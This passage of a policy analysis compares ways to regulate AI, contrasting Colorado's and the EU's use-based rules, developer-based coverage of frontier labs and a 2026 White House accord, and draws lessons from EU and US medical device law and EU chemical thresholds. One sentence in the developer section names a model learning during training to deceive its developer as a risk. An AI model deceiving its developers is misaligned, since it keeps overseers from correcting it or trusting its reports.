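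Colorado also treats the chat assistant differently from the EU. Its act exempts technology that answers questions or makes recommendations in natural language, provided that nobody has marketed, configured or intended it for consequential decisions and that an acceptable use policy prohibits such decisions. An assistant that its maker advertises in general terms, without mentioning hiring, could meet both conditions, but paragraph 12 would make it high-risk in the EU.

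A hotel in Denver that set up the assistant to rank applicants would probably lose the exemption, since it would have configured the technology for that purpose. But it would not have to document a model it did not build. It would have to notify applicants, explain a rejection within 30 days, let people correct wrong data, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. The hotel can do all of this without the maker's help, and for the most part the maker has documentation duties only if it marketed, configured or sold the assistant for such decisions. However, nobody has to test the ranking for bias before the hotel uses it to reject people. A rule that covers uses is easier to apply when the user can carry out its duties, but those duties tend to come after the decision.

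### Covering the developer instead

Some risks arise before anyone uses a system. A model might learn during training to deceive its developer, or a thief might copy it from the developer's servers. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that use-based laws address such risks poorly because users can seldom detect them. They also think these laws can burden more people than the alternatives, because every business that adopts AI has to work out whether it is covered.

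They also don't think the law should start from models. They object to compute thresholds for familiar reasons, and add others that also apply to a capability standard. If finding a dangerous capability brings a model under the law, a developer has a reason not to look for one. Some risks also don't come from any single model. A company might fail to guard a valuable training method, or quietly abolish the committee that checks its safety work. It might also have one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but knows little biology, and a weaker one that was trained on dangerous data about pathogens. An inspector might not worry about either model alone, but together they could be a serious threat.

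They propose instead to cover the companies at the frontier, of which they count five to ten in the United States, and to regulate how each manages its research, testing and security as a whole. Drug law can examine one product at a time, because a batch of pills that has left the factory does not normally become more dangerous through anything the manufacturer does later. Banking law supervises the bank, because a failure in its internal processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They think frontier AI is closer to banking, because developers keep changing their systems after release.

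Covering developers would also remove the need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, which the EU does with its one-third rule. A covered developer could report at regular intervals on new capabilities in anything it trains or runs, whatever it calls the result, and report major decisions in between.

The sample wording in one proposal covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is an illustration, and the proposal suggests spending on computing as another possible measure. Deciding which research counts toward the threshold would take judgment, because the definition covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks and adapt or reason as well as a typical human. Accountants would also have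 to divide shared costs. If a company spends $3 billion on chips and uses 30% of their time for this research and the rest to serve customers, the research share is $900 million, which is below the threshold. At 35%, the share is $1.05 billion and the company is covered.

### Revenue, spending and the companies they miss

California's SB 53 covers developers that pass the compute threshold, but its heavier duties apply only if a developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The four invented companies below show how much the choice of measure matters, and why a revenue threshold would work badly alone.

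| Company | Revenue above $500 million alone | California's heavier duties | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory: $15 billion revenue, $8 billion on general AI research, a model of 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up with no product yet: $20 million revenue, $1.2 billion on research, a model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
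| Supermarket chain: $40 billion revenue, $50 million on research, a model of 10^23 FLOP | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Security firm: $5 million revenue, $30 million on research, a model of 5 × 10^24 FLOP that is very good at breaking into networks | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

California's compute condition excludes the supermarket. Its revenue condition mainly exempts the start-up from the heavier duties, leaving the lighter ones in place. This exemption is hard to justify as relief for small businesses, since a company that can spend $1.2 billion on research can afford to write a safety framework. Research spending is a better measure of which developers are at the frontier, because investors fund the research long before customers do. But revenue is easier to verify, and using it avoids arguments about what counts as research.

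A developer rule can also cover a large company with harmless models, such as one that spends $1.5 billion on general models that turn out to be mediocre. Covering that company would cost little if its only duty were to disclose dangerous capabilities, since it would have little to disclose, but would be very expensive if the law required constant inspection like that of nuclear plants. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention both possibilities without choosing between them, so their argument about who should be covered doesn't show how much over-inclusion matters.

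The security firm is the harder case. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach might be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to many companies behind the frontier, and they say they have no very good answer. If only a few such firms had a given capability, a separate regime could cover them. If many did, controls on possessing and using the models might be necessary, but these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. Either way, they would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They argue, plausibly, that the frontier companies would still need supervision even then, but this leaves the security firm unregulated. A capability standard would at least cover it in principle.

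A developer could also try to avoid coverage by splitting up, for example by dividing $1.8 billion in research spending between two subsidiaries with $900 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already look through such arrangements, for example with banking law's tests of common control, and that evasion would be conspicuous among so few companies. California's rule on affiliates also looks through them when measuring revenue. Neither approach covers a spin-off that is actually independent. If ten researchers who know a powerful training method leave a laboratory and start their own company with $100 million, they have evaded nothing and the two companies have no common owner, but part of the risk has left the regulated company.

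### Six companies by name

The simplest way to cover developers is to name them. At the end of September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

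None of the six companies has to count FLOP or calculate its research budget to learn whether the accord applies, because the accord has no general criterion. For the same reason, a seventh company would not be covered automatically when it reached the frontier. The list includes no Chinese developer, and it also leaves out Microsoft and Amazon. The names on it can depend on how a corporate group is organised. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the AI company xAI as a participant, while The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists SpaceX. An auditor would need to know which parts of the group to examine.

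The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline does not currently break the law. Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering whether to give it legal force. According to Lawfare, the executive branch is also considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier AI developers, with appeals to a supervising agency and then to federal court. A binding scheme of that kind could not rely on the accord's six signatures to determine whom it covers. Its drafters would have to define "frontier AI developer" by compute, capability, spending or revenue.

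## Medical devices, where the maker's stated purpose decides the class

A list of covered uses protects few people if makers can avoid it by choosing which use to state. Medical device law is a good place to check whether this happens, because the EU has classified devices by their maker's stated purpose since 1993, and the AI Act defines "intended purpose" in much the same way.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) replaced the 1993 directive in 2021. Under it, a maker decides whether its product is a medical device and, if so, which of four classes it falls into, from I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III (highest). The maker of an ordinary class I device checks its own compliance. For class IIa and above, a notified body, an independent certifier overseen by a national authority, must assess the device before sale. The maker can then put the EU's CE mark on the device and sell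 it in every member state.

### Whether software is a device at all

A product is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease. The maker's label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation show what it intends. According to the *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised 2025) from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities, the risk of harm plays no part in this first decision. Software that plans shifts in an intensive care unit is therefore not a device, even though an unstaffed night shift could kill a patient, while a reading exercise meant to treat children's dyslexia is a device.

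The guidance takes software through five steps:

1. The product must turn input data into output data.
2. If it is an accessory to another device, or only operates one, the maker deals with it under the rules for that device or for accessories.
3. Otherwise it must do more than store, send or look up information.
4. It must do this for the benefit of individual patients, which leaves out software for population statistics.
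5. It must have one of the medical purposes in the legal definition.

In *Brain Products* (C-219/11, 2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether the maker's intention determines if a product is a medical device. The Dutch company BioSemi sold researchers a system called ActiveTwo, which records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. Its website stated that the system was not meant for diagnosing or treating disease. Brain Products, a competitor with a similar CE-marked system for clinics, argued that ActiveTwo needed certification too, because a doctor could use it for diagnosis. The Court held that a product needs no certification as a medical device if its maker did not intend it for medical purposes.

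So two machines could take the same measurements, and only one would have to meet medical device law. Covington's *CJEU Clarifies Medical Device Borderline* (2012) notes that the ruling leaves unclear what happens if a maker sells such a product to a hospital for medical use despite its own label. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had suggested that a product plainly suited only to medical use should count as a device whatever its maker wrote, but the Court did not take this up.

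In *Snitem* (C-329/16), the makers wanted medical device law to cover their software. France required a national certificate for software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. Philips France and a trade association argued that some of this software was already a CE-marked medical device, and that member states may not add further hurdles to such devices. In its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017*, the Court held that a function is a device if it compares a patient's data with the drug the doctor plans to prescribe and looks for dangerous interactions or excessive doses, even if the software never touches the patient. A program that only stores records, or names the generic version of a drug, is not a device. If a program has both kinds of function, only the medical module needs the CE mark.

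A third case, *Diagramm Halbach* (C-427/24), concerned blank hospital wristbands. The manufacturer's brochure cited statistics on medication errors, and a German fair-trading association argued that the distributor should have checked the wristbands for a CE mark. In July 2026 the Court held that they were not medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026) draws a two-part test from the ruling: the maker's description of the use must indicate a medical purpose, and the product must objectively be able to serve one. General statements about patient safety do not count as a description of use.

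The law firm adds that deleting medical words from the marketing of a real device does not take it out of the regulation. This seems to conflict with a test that requires a stated medical purpose, unless a plain description of what the product does can count as one, which it probably can. An app advertised with "enter your symptoms and see the likely causes" has a stated diagnostic purpose, although the word "diagnosis" never appears. A disclaimer beside that sentence would contradict it, whereas BioSemi's disclaimer matched a product sold for research. The Court has not yet ruled on an app like this.

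### A symptom checker under Rule 11

Suppose a company sells an app in the EU that takes a user's symptoms, lists likely conditions and advises whether to see a doctor. The app is a medical device because it has a diagnostic purpose, processes data about one person, and does more than look things up.

Under the 1993 directive, software that worked from typed answers usually fell under a catch-all rule that put it in class I, and no outsider had to examine it. Rule 11 of the MDR now puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa, or IIb if sudden changes in vital signs could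 put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

Almost no medical software is now in Class I, because the Medical Device Coordination Group interprets the part about information for decisions as covering almost everything such software does. Its guidance includes an indicative table, adapted from an international framework, that combines the patient's condition with the importance of the software's output.

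| Patient's condition | Software diagnoses or treats | Software drives the choice of care | Software only informs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical, such as a stroke | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious, such as depression | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The symptom checker covers everything from colds to strokes, and where several parts of a rule apply, the strictest one applies. If the maker says the app identifies the user's condition, it is in class III. The table suggests class IIb if the maker says the app sorts users by urgency, and class IIa if the maker says it offers background for a talk with a doctor. Careful wording can therefore lower the class by two steps, but it cannot bring the app back to class I unless the maker gives up the medical purpose.

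The table is also more lenient than the rule. An app that mistakes a heart attack for indigestion could cause a death however its maker describes it, which points to class III under the rule. The guidance similarly suggests class IIa for software that ranks chemotherapy options for a doctor, because the ranking only informs the choice, although a bad choice can be fatal. The guidance is not binding, so a notified body or a court could read the rule more strictly.

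The maker's stated purpose matters even more for apps that track fertility. According to the guidance, an app that predicts ovulation from body temperature and shows a red or green light is in class I if its maker offers it to couples who want a child. A separate rule puts software for contraception in class IIb, although both apps could use the same calculation. The stricter class for contraception is still reasonable, because an error there can lead to an unwanted pregnancy rather than a missed month of trying for a child.

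### What guidance and borderline procedures have settled

The guidance has settled many ordinary cases by example. Its 2025 revision also clarified that a search function using language processing goes beyond simple lookup if it helps to achieve a medical purpose, and that makers must mark which modules of a larger program are devices. Sobande (2025), in *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, found useful clarifications but no change of substance. OpenRegulatory, which advises software makers, wrote in its newsletter that the situation for class I software was a mess in 2020 to 2022 and still was after the revision. Finland's regulator, Fimea, tells makers on its *Software* page that deciding whether software is a device almost always takes a case-by-case assessment, which the maker must do.

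If a maker and its notified body disagree about a device's class, the national authority decides. Authorities also consult one another about borderline products under the Helsinki procedure, and a published manual collects the answers.

Even so, two countries can classify the same product differently. EU Law Radar reports that in *Lyocentre* (2013), the Court ruled that one member state's treatment of a product as a CE-marked device does not stop another from classifying it as a medicine. In *Dürr Dental*, a 2026 case about dental-surgery compressors CE-marked as machinery, the Court held that distributors generally do not have to verify the risk class, which unyer describes as the manufacturer's responsibility.

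### The American route

American law also asks what a product is for. A device is an article "intended for use in the diagnosis" or treatment of disease, among other purposes. But in 2016 Congress excluded some software that helps health professionals make decisions. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and other law firms explain, a software function is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

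- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic instrument.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

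The symptom checker doesn't qualify for exclusion from US device law because it advises patients. If the company sold the same list of likely conditions to doctors, with the reasons for each, the product could be excluded. It would still be a device in the EU, where the guidance covers software that recommends a diagnosis for an individual patient even when the reader is a doctor.

In 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interpreted the conditions narrowly. It treated software as a device if the software gave a doctor one specific recommendation rather than several options, or if it was for emergencies, when the doctor has no time to check the reasoning. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including a senior senator, thought the agency had added limits that were not in the statute.

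On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced that guidance. It will no longer enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is "clinically appropriate", provided the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency did not define the phrase. The new text also drops time-critical decisions as a reason for failing the third condition. According to Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things*, the FDA had defended some of the old positions a year earlier, when it rejected a petition against them. The agency made the change without seeking public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for a revision of this size.

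Congress had not changed a word of the statute. A standard based on purpose can therefore move a long way through interpretation alone.

The FDA's dispute with Whoop, a maker of fitness bands, shows the same shift for consumer products. Whoop's Blood Pressure Insights feature gave wearers a daily estimate of their blood pressure. Whoop regarded this as wellness information, which the FDA mostly leaves alone when the risk is low. In *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), a warning letter of 14 July, the agency replied that the feature was a device for diagnosing disease and that Whoop was selling it without clearance. It argued that blood pressure readings are inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so a wellness label could not change their meaning.

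Whoop refused to switch off its blood pressure feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and its guidance on decision support on the same day. According to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, the new wellness guidance allows blood pressure measurement outside device rules when the purpose is solely wellness. On 17 June the agency closed the case in a second letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), citing the new guidance and Whoop's changes to the product and its labelling.

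The outcome shows how much the stated purpose can matter, but not who was right in 2025, because both the product and the policy had changed by the end. A wearer may well skip a doctor's appointment or ask for tablets because of a reading, whether the device is labelled "wellness" or "medical".

### General language models that give medical advice

A maker's stated purpose is a worse guide to how people use a chat assistant than to how they use a fitness band, because users ask the assistant about their health whatever it is meant for. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which uses people's health records to help them understand test results and prepare for appointments. OpenAI says it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

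The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) argues that a maker's stated purpose should not settle whether its chatbot is a medical device. The FDA may infer intended use from any relevant source, including the product's design and the maker's knowledge of how customers use it. The article argues that if a company knows people will describe a lingering cough to its chatbot and builds nothing to stop them, it has designed the chatbot for that use.

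The argument that a missing safeguard proves medical intention is stronger for a product with "Health" in its name than for a general assistant. If a missing safeguard were enough, a search engine would be a medical device too. Under *Brain Products*, general-purpose software does not become a medical device in the EU just because somebody uses it in a hospital. Even the Advocate General's exception would cover only products made solely for medicine.

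*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested how easily two general models, GPT-4 and Llama-3, behave like medical devices. Each session began with instructions to stay within the FDA's conditions for software that is not a device, in particular not to issue specific directives or replace a professional's judgement. The researchers then asked for advice on preventive care, and after that for help with an emergency, such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose. They covered five medical fields and ran every scenario five times, which gave 25 emergency replies per model.

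None of the final replies on preventive care was device-like. In the emergencies, all 25 of GPT-4's replies were, as were 13 (52%) of Llama-3's. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's own guidance to the instructions did not change the overall rates. A more insistent plea for help also drew device-like advice, but the plea was mostly unnecessary.

With only twenty-five replies, Llama-3's true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from a third to 70%, even if the replies were independent of one another. The researchers judged all the advice clinically appropriate, yet their summary lists aspirin among Llama-3's suggestions for anaphylaxis and opioid overdose, and aspirin treats neither. Some of the other advice, such as giving naloxone after an overdose, is what any trained bystander should do, so "device-like" advice was not always advice that only a doctor should act on.

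The study's scoring is also out of date, because it relied on the 2022 guidance, under which a specific recommendation in an emergency was enough to make software a device. Under the 2026 guidance, a model that told a doctor to give adrenaline for anaphylaxis might escape enforcement, because only one option is appropriate. Some of the 38 replies would probably no longer count against the models, but finding out how many would require scoring them again. Both models are also several generations old.

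The finding about stated purposes is less dated. Written instructions about a product's legal limits did not keep either model within them, so a maker cannot assume that a disclaimer, or a similar line in the model's hidden instructions, will determine how the product behaves. Weissman and colleagues suggest two possible responses: a new kind of authorisation for "generalized" decision support, with no list of specific conditions, or approval of the firm instead of each product. The second resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal for frontier developers. Weissman's team cautions that nobody knows the best way to test such a broad product, and that approving firms would give uncertain guarantees of safety.

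A company can also build a narrow device around a general model. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes one such device, Prof. Valmed, which in 2025 became the first product based on a large language model to receive a CE mark as a medical device, in class IIb. It uses a GPT-4 model to answer doctors' questions from a curated database of guidelines and published research. Its maker stated a medical purpose and accepted an outside assessment, but the underlying general model remains outside device law.

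Risk management is harder for a medical product built on a large language model than for a thermometer. The maker of a medical device starts from a defined purpose and works out what could go wrong. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that the general capabilities of these models conflict with that method, since a model can do many things its maker never set out to offer.

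### From device class to AI Act tier

A medical device's class also helps decide its tier under the AI Act, because Article 6(1) depends on whether the product law requires an outside assessment. Device law requires one from class IIa upwards. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission explains that the AI Act adopts each product law's risk classification unchanged.

| Software, assuming that it uses AI | Under device law | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
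|---|---|---|
| Staff planning for a hospital | Not a device | No |
| Fertility tracker for couples who want a child | Class I | No |
| The same tracker, sold for contraception | Class IIb | Yes |
| Symptom checker | Class IIa, IIb or III | Yes |

Rule 11 therefore affected the symptom checker's status under the AI Act as well as sending it to a notified body. If software like it had stayed in class I, it would have stayed out of the Act's high-risk tier, unless its use appeared in Annex III, as emergency triage does. A maker that wins a lower class avoids both sets of duties, so it has more reason to argue for one. But it cannot use the Article 6(3) exception, which applies only to the uses in Annex III.

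Some product laws let a maker assess its own product if it follows official technical standards in full. Under the draft guidelines, the European Commission would still treat such a product as high-risk, because lawmakers considered it risky enough to need either an outside check or mandatory standards.

The requirements for a high-risk system depend on which section of Annex I lists the product law. For laws in Section A, which include the MDR, the AI Act's own requirements apply in full from 2 August 2028. For laws in Section B, such as those on cars and aircraft, hardly any of the Act applies directly, and the EU has to write AI requirements into each sector's rules instead.

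In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed a revision of the device regulations that would move them from Section A to Section B and put some software in lower classes. A symptom checker that fell to class I would no longer be high-risk. One that stayed in a higher class would still be high-risk, but nearly all of its maker's duties would come from device law. Osborne Clarke still described the revision as pending at the end of July 2026, so makers have to prepare for the 2028 date without knowing which regime will apply.

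### What carries over to AI

Classifying products by stated purpose seems to work well in device law when makers need to claim that purpose to sell the product. A company that wants hospitals to buy its stroke software has to say that the software detects strokes, and the MDR requires clinical evidence for that claim. If the company disclaimed the purpose, it would avoid review by a notified body but lose those customers. The maker of a general assistant loses much less by disclaiming a medical purpose, because people will ask the assistant about their chest pain without any advertising. Paragraph 12 of the AI Act's draft guidelines is meant to correct for this by counting high-risk uses that the provider has not consistently excluded.

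Rule 11's minimum class would also transfer well to AI rules. Diagnostic software needs an outside assessment however modestly its maker describes it. Article 6(3) of the AI Act sets no such minimum, so a provider that describes its system as preparatory may leave the high-risk tier.

The use of outside assessors transfers less well to AI rules. Notified bodies see only the products that makers bring to them, so they never see an app whose maker has wrongly decided that it is not a device. For most uses listed in the AI Act, including hiring, providers assess their own compliance, so even correctly classified systems get no outside assessment before sale. Assessment also has limits in medicine. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 AI devices that the FDA had approved by August 2024, which found that 24% had no clinical performance study and only 2% of the investigations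 were randomised trials.

Competitors do some of the checking that assessors cannot. A rival's complaint led to *Brain Products*, and a fair-trading association brought the wristband case. A CV-ranking company that pays for documentation and bias testing has the same reason to report a rival that does not. But it would first have to find out what the rival's product does, and a buyer's hiring software is harder to inspect than a machine on sale to clinics.

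Device law also benefited from having time to develop and from products with narrow uses. The courts decided *Brain Products* 19 years after the first directive, and *Snitem* five years later. Most devices kept one purpose for years, so each ruling stayed useful, whereas a general AI assistant may gain new abilities several times a year.

Two kinds of evidence would help show whether a maker's stated purpose is a workable basis for classifying general-purpose AI. First, providers could let independent researchers count the conversations in which users ask for a diagnosis or a treatment decision despite a disclaimer. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that the public increasingly relies on general models for health decisions, but a regulator needs to know whether such requests make up 1% of use or 20%. Second, researchers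 could repeat the study by Weissman and colleagues with current models, the 2026 guidance and far more than 25 replies per model.

The most useful test would be to have assessors classify a random sample of health apps whose makers call them class I or not devices at all. The assessors would judge each app by its behaviour, without knowing the maker's answer. If they agreed with the makers about 95% of the time, stated purposes would look reliable for narrow products, and only general ones would remain in doubt. If they disagreed with the makers on a third of the apps, the AI Act would have copied a method that was already failing in medicine.

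## Chemicals, where numerical limits and fixed definitions decide

EU chemical law ties many duties to a number, such as the tonnes a company sells in a year or a substance's share of a product's weight. A company cannot change these numbers by rewording a claim, whereas the maker of a symptom checker can move it to another class that way. Supporters of bright-line rules expect such numbers to keep working. Critics expect them to go out of date, or expect companies to design products around them. Chemical regulators have used numbers and open-ended standards for long enough to test both predictions.

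### Tonnes as a stand-in for exposure

The main EU law on chemicals is REACH, a 2006 regulation on their registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The registration file describes the substance's properties, and more data are due at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. A company in a higher band must also supply everything required in the lower bands, according to HSENI, Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator.

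| Tonnes a year per company | What the file must add | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | No registration | |
| 1 to 10 | Basic data (Annex VII) | Flammability, a bacterial test for genetic damage, tests on water fleas and algae |
| 10 to 100 | More data (Annex VIII) and a chemical safety report | A 28-day animal study, a short test on fish |
| 100 to 1,000 | Proposals for longer tests (Annex IX) | A 90-day animal study, a study of harm to unborn animals |
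| 1,000 or more | Proposals for the most demanding tests (Annex X) | A study of fertility and offspring |

Legislators wanted more data on substances that reach more people and rivers. Nobody can measure that contact in advance for thousands of substances, but every company knows how much it sells. Tonnage is therefore a proxy for exposure, as training compute is for capability, and it can mislead in similar ways. Five hundred tonnes of a substance that never leaves a sealed reactor may reach nobody, while five tonnes in a perfume go straight onto people's skin. REACH addresses the first case by requiring less data on substances kept under strict control inside a factory. The lowest tonnage band also involves some judgement, because companies can leave out most toxicity data for certain long-established substances unless there are signs of danger. ECHA's *Steps to gather information for low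 tonnage substances* (2017) includes scenarios that justify a full set.

Suppose a company starts importing a paint solvent. In the first year it imports 800 kilograms and has nothing to register. At 6 tonnes it must submit the basic data, and at 40 tonnes the 28-day study and the safety report. The next year it imports 90 tonnes of pure solvent and 400 tonnes of paint that is 5% solvent. According to the Chemical Industries Association, a British trade body, a company must add up a substance across all the mixtures it imports. The paint therefore adds 20 tonnes, bringing the total to 110. The company must tell ECHA at once that it has reached the next band, and propose the 90-day study.

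The registration rules, reproduced in REACHonline's *Title II*, count volume "per manufacturer or importer". If two importers bring in 55 tonnes each, neither has to propose the 90-day study, although painters and rivers are exposed to the same 110 tonnes. The two must register jointly and share data, but their joint file only has to meet the requirements for the member with the larger volume. If 138 companies imported about 800 kilograms each, none would have to register the solvent. This applies even if the importers belong to one corporate group, because REACH counts each legal entity separately, whereas California adds up the revenue of a developer's affiliates.

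Companies can also move down a band by selling less. APA Engineering, a compliance vendor, reports that a registrant who moves down after seeing ECHA's draft decision on its file must now prove the previous year's volume. Britain, which kept its own version of REACH after leaving the EU, made moving up a band harder to reverse. CIRS Group's *The Latest UK REACH Update* gives the example of a company that sells 990 tonnes one year and 1,001 the next. Because it has exceeded 1,000 tonnes once, it keeps the registration date for the top band.

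The bands let a company work out from its own records which data it owes, but they do not ensure that the data are good. Companies write the files themselves, and before a chemical is sold, ECHA mainly checks that its file is complete. The European Commission's 2018 review of REACH identified non-compliant files as one of the law's main problems. ECHA found important safety information missing in about three quarters of the detailed checks it completed that year. That share probably overstates the problem, because the agency tends to pick files it has reason to doubt. In 2020 the EU raised the minimum share of files that ECHA must check in each band from 5% to 20%.

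### A percentage of what?

REACH also has a limit of 0.1% by weight for "substances of very high concern", such as those that cause cancer. If an article contains more than that, its supplier must tell business customers. Consumers can ask too, and retailers then have 45 days to answer, according to *EU Court ruled for stricter interpretation of REACH chemicals regulation* by BEUC, the European consumer organisation. The producer or importer must also notify ECHA if the articles together contain more than a tonne of the substance a year.

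Suppose a 12-kilogram bicycle has two 100-gram rubber handlebar grips, each containing 5 grams of a listed plasticiser. The plasticiser makes up 0.08% of the bicycle, which is below the 0.1% limit, but 5% of each grip, which is 50 times the limit. A customer who bought the grips separately could find out about the plasticiser, but one who bought the bicycle might not.

In 2011 the Commission and ECHA told companies to calculate a substance's concentration using the weight of the whole product. France, Germany and several other countries disagreed, and the German Environment Ministry's *European judges strengthen right to information about dangerous substances in articles* explains why with the example of a bike handle. French retailers and DIY chains sued over their government's stricter reading and lost, even though the Commission's guidance supported them. According to the Court of Justice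 of the European Union's *Articles incorporated as components of a complex product must be notified* (2015), a summary of the judgment in case C-106/14, an article remains an article when a manufacturer builds it into something larger, so the limit applies to each article.

The ruling also settled which companies must notify ECHA. A bicycle factory in the EU that buys its grips does not have to, because the grip maker does. A company that imports finished bicycles counts as the importer of the grips, and it is not excused if its foreign supplier will not say what is in them. If it imports 120,000 of these bicycles a year, they contain 1.2 tonnes of plasticiser and it must notify ECHA. If it imports 80,000, it does not have to notify ECHA, but it must still tell its customers about the plasticiser.

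For these grips, the judgment had the same effect as cutting the limit by a factor of 60, although the limit itself did not change. The amount of plasticiser a pair could contain before anyone had to disclose it fell from 12 grams to 0.2 grams. Companies had followed the official guidance for four years, and Jones Day's *EU Court Clarifies Article Containing SVHC but Questions Remain* (2015) warned that authorities could enforce the new reading immediately. Identifying the affected component in complex articles seemed unworkable to the law firm. Orgalime, a European engineering industry association, made a similar complaint on behalf of small firms in its *Comments on draft ECHA REACH Guidance on Requirements for Substances in Articles*.

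ECHA's *Guidance on requirements for substances in articles* (2017) then had to explain where one article ends and the next begins. The consultancy Anthesis cites its example of an unpainted bicycle frame welded from steel tubes as a case of several articles joined together. Joining articles can also create a new article if the result meets the legal definition. Someone still has to judge what gives an object its function before anyone can calculate the percentage.

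### Which compounds count as PFAS

PFAS, or per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances, are synthetic compounds in which fluorine atoms replace hydrogen on some of the carbon atoms. Manufacturers use them in non-stick pans, rain jackets and firefighting foam. People call them "forever chemicals" because they, or the compounds they turn into, break down extremely slowly.

The most widely used definition comes from the OECD (2021), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and DHI's *PFAS, PFOS, PFOA* reproduces it in full. With a few exceptions, a compound counts as a PFAS if it has at least one carbon atom with two or three fluorine atoms and no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine. According to TURI's *PFAS selected definitions summary 2020* (2020), an American defence act uses similar wording, "at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom", and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had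 no definition at the time. The EPA's chemicals programme later adopted a narrower definition than the OECD's, which in its main form requires two neighbouring carbon atoms that both carry fluorine and no hydrogen.

| Compound | OECD and US defence act | EPA chemicals programme |
|---|---|---|
| PFOA, formerly used to make non-stick coatings | Yes | Yes |
| GenX, a replacement for PFOA | Yes | Yes |
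| Trifluoroacetic acid, which some refrigerants turn into | Yes | No |
| Fluoxetine, an antidepressant sold as Prozac | Yes | No |
| Difluoromethane, a refrigerant | No | No |

Any two chemists filling in this table from the structural formulas will get the same answers, so the definitions make good bright lines. But they lead to very different totals. In 2023, chemists who applied the OECD's wording to PubChem, a public database of structures, counted about 7 million compounds. The same year, the EPA counted at least 1,462 that its reporting rule for PFAS would cover. The totals differ partly because PubChem includes many structures that nobody has ever sold, and partly because the definitions differ, as the third and fourth rows show.

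The OECD cautioned that belonging to the class does not show whether a compound is harmful. A ban based on the OECD's definition would therefore need exemptions, such as for medicines. A narrower definition needs fewer exemptions but leaves gaps, and a list of named compounds leaves the most gaps.

PFOA is the best-known example of a gap in rules that name specific chemicals. In 2006, eight companies agreed with the EPA to phase it out by 2015, and DuPont replaced it with GenX, a close relative with a shorter chain and an oxygen atom in the middle. A rule that names PFOA does not cover GenX. Researchers later found GenX in the Cape Fear River in North Carolina, downstream of the factory that made it, and in 2019 the EU listed it as a substance of very high concern. The EPA set a limit for GenX in drinking water in 2024, then announced the next year that it would withdraw the limit. American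 law on cleaning up contaminated land still identifies some chemicals by name. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs EPA Forever Chemicals Rules* reports that a federal appeals court upheld the EPA's decision to list the two most common PFAS as hazardous.

A rule covering the whole chemical class would have included GenX from the start. DuPont's switch from PFOA to GenX is the clearest evidence that companies respond to numerical limits and lists of named substances by moving to something the rule doesn't cover, though it doesn't show bad faith. DuPont had agreed to give up PFOA and needed a substitute that did the same job, and closely related compounds were the most likely to do it.

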